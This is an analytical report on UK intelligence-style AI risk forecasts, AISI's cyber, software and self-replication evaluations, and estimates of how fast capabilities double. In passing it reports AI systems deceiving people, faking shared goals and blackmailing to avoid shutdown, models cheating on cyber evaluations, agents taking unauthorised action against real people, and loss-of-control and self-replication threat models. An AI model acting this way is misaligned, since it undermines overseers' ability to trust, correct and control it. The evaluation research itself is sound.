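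Annex B expresses many of its judgements in fixed terms from the Probability Yardstick, an official scale that assigns a range of percentages to each term. It uses every term on the scale except the lowest. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common scale of this kind in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story about its public updates on the war in Ukraine. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose team belongs to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, now looks after the Yardstick.

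| Term | Probability | Example from Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Developers will release larger, better language models |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as everyone else |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Risks to physical security will rise |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up work on quantum computing, new materials or biotechnology |
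| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements do not come from numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than they have. They use a scale that defines these words because one reader might otherwise take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%.

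The same guidance describes a second rating, of high, moderate or low confidence, for how solid the basis for a judgement is. Without it, readers cannot tell whether an analyst called an event "unlikely" after years of detailed reporting or after one afternoon with thin evidence. Annex B has no confidence ratings. This is a serious gap in a document without references, because readers have no other way to judge how much evidence supports a statement.

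Annex B also uses many expressions that are not on the scale. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who do this should explain what they mean, but Annex B includes no such explanation. For instance, it states that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. Since "could" has no percentage and "large" has no threshold, almost any outcome would fit.

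Some of the firmest statements in Annex B give little information. It uses "almost certainly" ten times, but three times only to predict that unanticipated threats or risks will emerge.

### Four statements about 2025

Forecasts like these are hard to score. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance may be right even if it happens, because such events should happen about three times in ten. A fair test needs many forecasts at each level of probability, and Annex B has only two that use "unlikely" by itself. Its deadlines are also vague. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year, and one passage refers to the next 18 months, which would run to about April 2025. Later evidence still shows which statements were broadly right.

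A 2023 forecast judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. According to the Government Office for Science, Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 in which AI had carried out 80–90% of the work. The campaign still needed people, so the forecast held, but a minister who read "unlikely" in 2023 might not have expected AI to come so close. The forecast also gave no estimate for partial automation, which can do a lot of harm.

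**Open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025.** This forecast also held. Closed models have stayed ahead, though by only about three months, according to the same GO-Science report. The size of the lead matters more for security than who holds it, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Annex B said only that open models had mostly lagged behind, without estimating the gap.

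**The pace of development was unlikely to slow before 2025.** Figures from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, support this. In March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes around half the time, and by February 2026 they could do the same with tasks of 12 hours. Most of that period falls after the annex's horizon, and software is only one field, but the figures show no sign of a slowdown. The annex described it as unclear whether better models would lead to much better practical applications by 2025.

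Annex B forecast that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. GO-Science's examples of misuse from 2025 fit this forecast well. Besides the espionage campaign, North Korean operatives used AI to obtain jobs fraudulently at large American companies. Spying and fraud are old crimes that AI made faster and cheaper. The forecast fits less well with research, also cited by GO-Science, in which AI systems deceived people, pretended to share their goals or resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Annex B mentioned unpredictable AI systems in passing, but did not list loss of control among the most significant risks.

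The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, has continued this kind of assessment for cyber attacks. It published one in January 2024 that looked two years ahead and another in May 2025 that looked ahead to 2027, both using the same yardstick. Like Annex B, they present judgements and do not report test scores. They are much narrower than Annex B and mostly leave out terrorism, fraud and disinformation.

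### Disagreement over loss of control

Experts disagreed most sharply about whether people might lose control of advanced AI. The UK government's discussion paper describes two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too costly or risky. This would not require any AI system to seek power. Alternatively, a system might actively reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures.

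The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from goals the developers never intended. Officials listed early signs that models could manipulate people, help with hacking and do some of the tasks involved in copying themselves, but wrote that these abilities were not yet enough to pose significant risks.

This breakdown is useful because sceptics can reject different parts of it. Some of the sceptics officials cited doubted that AI would ever become capable enough. Others thought that highly capable systems would be easy to control, or that nobody could sensibly assess such hypothetical events. Some researchers, by contrast, considered loss of control the default result of how companies were developing AI.

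Officials wrote that "experts in AI significantly disagree" on how likely a loss of control is. They also wrote that many experts thought it very unlikely and that many were concerned it was a real possibility. Both statements are probably true, but using "many" for both groups hides their relative size. The summary is fair to both sides but gives a minister little idea of how worried to be. Officials had a reason to avoid numbers, since no survey they cited had put this exact question to a representative group.

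In Annex A, GO-Science staff wrote instead that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, by which they meant human extinction or the collapse of society. This is a weak claim, because evidence can rarely rule out anything about a technology that does not yet exist. But a government that accepts it has grounds to investigate the risk without first showing that the risk is likely.

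Staff added in the summary that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. On the probability yardstick used in both Annex A and Annex B, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, which would imply that these experts saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Staff almost certainly meant the phrase in its everyday sense, because they later describe the same experts as seeing a very low likelihood and few plausible routes to disaster. "Remote chance", the yardstick's term for 5% or less, would have been closer to that meaning.

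The experts agreed more about which abilities would be dangerous than about when those abilities might appear. They were most concerned about systems that could act autonomously, avoid being shut down, copy themselves, cooperate with other capable AI systems, improve themselves, or behave differently in training than in real use. In October 2023 there were no generally accepted tests for any of these abilities.

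## AISI's own tests of cyber, software and self-replication tasks

AISI began to fill this gap in April 2024, when it tested five language models already in public use. It published the results the following month in its first technical post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024).

AISI's own tests meant the government no longer had to rely on what developers reported about their products. AISI could write questions that had never been online, give every model the same tools and decide what counted as success. But outsiders can't inspect most of the tasks or repeat the tests, so they have to trust AISI's marking, as readers of the 2023 papers had to trust OpenAI's. Unlike OpenAI, AISI has no product to sell. It has also published Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, so other researchers can examine the method.

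### Five models in April 2024

AISI's first cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a security weakness to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. They are easy to mark because a flag is either right or wrong. AISI took 83 challenges from a competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and had experts write 10 new ones.

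The best models solved more than half of the school challenges. On the university set, they could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar file did but made no progress on the other kinds of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so AISI concluded that leaked answers probably didn't explain the scores. This is reasonable, but with only ten private challenges, one extra success adds ten percentage points, so AISI could easily have missed a modest advantage from leaked answers.

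AISI graded software tasks by how long an expert engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a problem on a Linux computer, would take less than an hour. Long ones, such as building a web application, could take four to 20 hours. Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks, and a third completed fewer than 10%. No model finished a long task, though some runs reached early milestones. On short tasks the models often made small errors, such as syntax mistakes. On long ones they drew up good plans but didn't test their work enough, and sometimes wrongly reported that they had finished a step.

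The models did best in science. AISI asked them more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions, and most models scored about as well as people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Another language model marked the answers. In less than 1% of cases it accepted an answer that human markers had rejected, but it agreed with them only moderately about partial credit. AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with harmful requests. Using simple attacks, it got every model tested to comply with almost every harmful question at least once in five tries.

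### Why the 2024 scores don't line up

AISI published two more sets of results late that year, both from pre-release tests it had run with its American counterpart. The first, on 19 November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1. In reporting the o1 test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the agent's design as part of the method.

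Both of these reports name the model, but in May 2024 AISI had called its five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Outsiders can't tell whether an earlier Claude or GPT model was among them, so they can't compare these reports with the May results to follow one company's models through the year.

AISI also changed how it scored cyber tasks. In the April 2024 tests, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. For the Trends Report, AISI averaged the results of all attempts instead. A model with a 9% chance of success on each attempt would score about 25% under the first rule (1 − 0.91³) and 9% under the second. Plotting the 2024 and 2025 cyber scores on the same chart would therefore understate progress.

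The software results are closer in method, because even in 2024 AISI averaged its results on the short tasks over ten runs. But it drew most of those tasks from public collections, and the Trends Report's headline software figure covers tasks of an hour or more.

### Four levels of cyber skill

For the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute sorted its cyber tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them.

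| Level | Experience a person would need | Examples of people at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cyber security, but some technical skill | Data analyst, engineer |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Opportunistic criminal, less-skilled hacker for hire |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developer, analyst in a security team |
| Expert | At least 10 years | Veteran with deep knowledge of both attack and defence |

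The boundaries between levels are imprecise. In the report's glossary, apprentice level means one to three years of experience, as in the table, but in its list of milestones it means less than one year. The levels also describe single tasks, so a model that completes some apprentice-level tasks can't necessarily do an apprentice's job.

AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. A model's score for a level was its average success rate across all the tasks at that level. For example, if a level had four tasks and a model succeeded ten times on the first, seven on the second, three on the third and never on the fourth, its score would be 50%.

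The averages in the Trends Report don't distinguish between a model that completes half of the tasks every time and the rest never, and one that completes every task half the time. Both would score 50%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. Given ten tries at each task, the second model would almost certainly complete any given task at least once, while the first would still fail half of them.

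The best models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that no model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

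### Software and self-replication

Performance on software tasks rose about as steeply. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Experts estimated the task lengths without AISI timing people, so "an hour" is approximate. The tasks were also well defined, unlike much of a programmer's work. A model that fails more than half the time still needs someone to check its work, but the 2023 models were hardly worth using for these tasks.

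The discussion paper noted in 2023 that models could do some of the tasks involved in copying themselves. AISI later measured this with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers. The tasks cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task, the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

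The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. These figures cover 11 of the 20 tasks, and AISI gave no reason for leaving out the other nine. With so few tasks, each one accounts for about nine percentage points of the overall success rate.

All 11 tasks are simplified versions of what a system would have to do in reality. A real system would also have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. With an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. Actual results varied more between stages. In the third quarter of 2025, the best five models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. An average doesn't show how weak the weakest stage is, and the whole attempt depends heavily on that stage.

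AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions. It had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself without being told to. RepliBench measures the ability to self-replicate, so even a score of 100% would not show whether a model would ever use that ability.

### What scaffolds and budgets add

AISI used SWE-bench, a public benchmark of real problems from software projects, to show how much scaffolds affect scores. One line on its chart shows the best model of each period with a basic scaffold, and another shows the best combination of model and scaffold built by then.

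The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". AISI did not make clear whether this was a relative increase or one in percentage points. If the basic version solved 30 problems in 100, the better scaffolds would solve 42 with a relative increase of 40%, or 70 with an increase of 40 percentage points.

With only a basic scaffold, the new models on the chart never matched the previous generation's best agent. A tester who gave a new model basic tools could therefore have concluded that AI had got worse. The gap between models with basic scaffolds and the best agents narrowed in 2025, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had started to matter less, because the benchmark may have been close to saturation or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the newest models.

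In an experiment of its own, AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold for cyber tasks by refining its instructions and tools. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no change to the model. To reach a 25% success rate, the new scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as a scaffold that AISI had not optimised.

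It is unclear how far this gain would carry over to new tasks. In the main text, AISI described it as an improvement on its "development set", the tasks on which developers try out changes, but according to the chart's caption, staff did the two weeks of work on a separate set of tasks. If they measured the gain on the same tasks they had used for tuning, part of it may reflect a good fit to those tasks.

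A ten-point difference between two models released a few months apart could come entirely from the scaffold. But apprentice-level cyber scores have risen by more than 40 points since 2023, so better scaffolds of this kind probably don't explain most of that rise.

Testers can fairly compare models across years in two ways. Keeping the scaffold the same shows how much the models have improved, while giving each model the best scaffold of its day shows what a user could have done with it. AISI acknowledged that it did not always build a special scaffold for each model, so its scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

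The token budget, which limits how much a model can read and write during an attempt, causes a similar problem. In its April 2026 post, AISI gave every model since November 2022 a limit of 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels of cyber task. For the two harder levels, it allowed 50 million tokens and included only models released since August 2025. The chart for the easier levels is therefore better for comparing models over a long period. In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising these limits changed how capable agents seemed and how fast the frontier seemed to move.

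Cheating can inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the flag by an unintended shortcut, automatic marking may record a success even though the model hasn't shown the skill being tested. This risk grows as models become more capable, because they can find more shortcuts.

### Cyber ranges and a caveat overtaken

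Capture-the-flag challenges usually test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to complete a long sequence of actions by itself.

In the Trends Report, AISI published results for the first three of nine flags in one range, testing each flag separately. Models increasingly reached the easiest of the three, but success rates for the other two stayed low. AISI concluded that models "still struggle" with realistic multi-stage attacks. This fairly described models released up to October 2025 but was out of date about four months after the report appeared.

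In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

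Progress looks more sudden if one counts only finished attacks. Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos Preview finished 30%, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. Schaeffer and colleagues had described the same effect in benchmark scores. Both measures matter to a network's owner, because only a finished attack gives the intruder full control, and the number of steps completed gives some warning that one is coming.

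AISI's test was easier than a real attack. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which was small and had weak security. Nobody actively defended the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the office IT part of the range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

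OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news, and in 3 of 10 according to another news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. If the nine successes of the two Mythos versions were spread at random over their 20 attempts, a gap of three or more successes between the versions would appear over a third of the time. The expert-level scores don't settle the ranking either. Figures from gentic.news put GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos Preview by 71.4% to 68.6%, but AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in April, so the two scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than the scores of the two models. The success on Cooling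 Tower is more informative because no model had completed that range before.

### Zero Energy

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would no longer be hard enough to separate the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

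Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, including automatic protection on individual machines, and AISI did not plant a route for attackers to find. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave it no further guidance.

Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. An unrelated technical fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

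| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
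| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it might not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, though. Because all three models faced the same range, this comparison is better evidence of rapid progress than the contrast with The Last Ones, a different network that AISI used for tests in April. AISI could not measure precisely how much harder Zero Energy was. It also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

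The newer Astra model was also faster and cheaper. Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would take.

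AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top tier of the company's own scale for cyber risk.

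These results partly answer the question AISI left open in April. Models can now break into a small network with good security and no planted weakness, at least if nobody is monitoring it. Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond, so AISI still doesn't know whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access to a live network.

Some features of the test made it easier than AISI had intended. A configuration mistake gave the models too much initial access to internal systems. They had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker with a foothold. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the last few months of security updates.

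The models' own safeguards were off too. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI added tighter restrictions before launch. The results therefore show what the model can do if someone removes or bypasses those restrictions. Public users of the released version would face more obstacles.

Other features could have made the attack harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access either. This was a sensible precaution, since AISI had disclosed earlier in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

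AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model could improve them. It plans to test other companies' models on the range. In the next version, it will run attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it, so that the configuration mistake no longer makes it hard to distinguish breaking in from moving around inside.

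## Estimates of the speed of progress and of the lag of open models

AISI can't put results from different cyber ranges on one scale. To compare models across years, it uses the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR devised this measure, mainly for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which AISI applies to cyber security.

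A time horizon of two hours indicates how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How to estimate a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues first worked out how long each of 170 tasks takes a person. The tasks ranged from picking the file most likely to contain a password, which takes seconds, to programming projects of eight hours or more. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. If several people completed a task, its length was the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

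Each model then attempts the tasks, and a program marks the results. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's record. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The researchers choose the two numbers that best fit the model's successes and failures: h, which is the time horizon, and b, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever b is. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, which here is 15 minutes.

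Finally, the researchers plot the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fit an exponential trend. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

For the Trends Report, AISI applied this method to its own cyber tasks, but used experts' estimates of how long each task would take instead of timing people. By May 2026 it had timed people on more than a third of the tasks. METR also relies on estimates for long tasks, which are the most expensive to time. In January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

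### From eight months to less than five

In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute found that the 50% time horizon for cyber tasks had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year.

AISI described eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. It didn't explain the bound next to the figure, but an appendix suggests one reason. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version and plotted the result at the original release date. This makes the early models look better than they were at launch and the trend look flatter.

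In February 2026, AISI internally estimated a much shorter doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. It published the estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. The new estimate used an 80% success rate instead of 50%, but that probably doesn't explain the change, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both success rates.

The choice of starting date may explain more of the difference between the two estimates. The Trends Report's chart begins in early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem step by step) appeared. When METR (2026) re-estimated its own trend in January with more tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 but 89 days for those released since 2024. AISI called its revision an acceleration.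 Growth does seem to have been faster in the later period, but the revision doesn't show that the rate changed between November and February.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software and research | 50% | 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| AISI, December 2025 | Cyber | 50% | Early 2023 | Roughly 8 months (upper bound) | 2.8-fold |
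| METR, January 2026 | Software and research | 50% | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Software and research | 50% | 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, from METR's data, May 2026 | Software and research | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

By the time AISI published the 4.7-month estimate, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had done substantially better than either the eight-month or the 4.7-month trend implied. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate didn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

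### The token budget changes the trend

AISI made the 4.7-month estimate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reported that this limit had affected the trend. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

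Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The limit also holds back newer models more than older ones, because newer models make better use of a large budget. An older model that gets stuck after a million tokens would fail even without the limit, but a newer model that would have solved the task after ten million tokens is counted as failing only because of it.

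AISI did not convert the steeper trend into a new doubling time. If the trend with a 4.7-month doubling time were 60% steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, or 17-fold growth a year. This is only an illustration, because the two results cover different periods, but it shows that the budget can matter as much as the models included in the trend.

Testing with 2.5 million tokens shows AISI how much more models can do with a fixed amount of computing, while testing with 50 million comes closer to showing what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Neither budget gives the one correct rate of progress, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a technical paper behind this work, recommends reporting capability across a range of budgets instead of as a single score.

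In late November, the posts listed on AISI's website included no newer estimate of the doubling time. METR updated its own measurements that month. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

### Too few long tasks

Critics have long complained that these trends depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. A developer whose model happened to be good at a few of them could have seemed to advance the frontier.

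METR responded by enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubling the number that take at least eight hours. This raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considered the new collection better but acknowledged that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

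AISI's problem is worse because only six of its cyber tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Testers need tasks that a model sometimes fails in order to find the point at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

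METR has reached a similar ceiling and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had affected older models less.

### Errors in the human times

Many errors in AISI's estimated task times don't affect the doubling time, so the use of estimates is a less serious weakness than it seems. If experts overestimated the time for every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would be the same.

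Errors in experts' time estimates make the trend wrong only if they change with the length of the task. For example, experts might be right about ten-minute tasks but think that a five-hour task takes ten hours. An apparent rise from ten minutes to ten hours is 5.9 doublings, but the real rise, to five hours, is 4.9. The true doubling time is then about 20% longer than the estimate, or 5.7 months instead of 4.7.

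A reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this distinction. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

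### Which tasks, and how reliably

AISI's and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a program can mark the results, which also lets developers train models on similar tasks. METR (2026), in a January post by one of the original paper's main authors, conceded that it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating how well models do in practice.

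Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure this effect by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. This supports the trend more than it supports any particular horizon. METR marked even the messier tasks automatically, so the comparison doesn't cover work that only a person can judge.

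METR added some work of that kind in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons also differ greatly between fields. The Trends Report cites METR's finding that they are growing in mathematics and in operating a computer by looking at the screen, as well as in software. The growth may be similar, but the January post puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A doubling time for cyber tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a task AI can complete in another field.

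A more practical objection to the 50% threshold is that few people would delegate a job to a system that fails half the time. METR agrees that a time horizon doesn't show which tasks are safe to delegate, and notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds more than 98% of the time. It chose 50% because a 50% horizon is easier to measure. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in them, since a few broken tasks could keep every model below 99%.

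AISI went part of the way by raising the required success rate to 80%, which gives much shorter time horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons but followed a similar trend. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks, while METR initially estimated the same model's 50% horizon on software tasks at about two hours. The similar trends at 50% and 80% are weaker confirmation than they seem, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

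### Can a doubling time avoid being a forecast?

AISI wrote that the Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast". In May it added that the curve behind its newer estimate was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. This is strictly correct, because a doubling time only summarises the performance of past models.

AISI adopted METR's method but disclaimed its use for forecasting, which was one of the reasons METR developed it. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to predict that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. The January post describes that extrapolation as one of the project's two most important results.

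Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, also used doubling times this way in January 2026. Starting from a time horizon of about five hours and applying the long-run doubling time, she reached a figure somewhat below 20 hours for the end of the year, then raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the five-hour model. The plausible range for that estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to prove her wrong, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

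Journalists, too, treated AISI's trend as a forecast. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded it, the trade publication Help Net Security ran the headline *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had published an estimate of past growth, but within five months the press was describing it as a projection that had been too low.

Estimates of past growth in cyber abilities were almost bound to be read as forecasts, because ministers mainly need them as a guide to what may come next. AISI says that it tracks the rate to help governments prepare. In its press release on the Trends Report, the UK government wrote that the duration of some cyber tasks "is roughly doubling every eight months". The present tense invites readers to assume that the trend will continue, and the release omits that eight months was an upper bound on the doubling time.

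Extending the line is risky because small differences in the doubling time compound. After two years, a one-hour horizon becomes eight hours if it doubles every eight months, and about 34 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. The May post is more useful than the Trends Report for judging how uncertain such forecasts are, because AISI gave the starting date, the success rate, the token limit and the effect of leaving out single models, and reported that the latest models no longer fitted the line.

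Some critics think such extrapolations already fail outside the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, METR-style horizons inferred from the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

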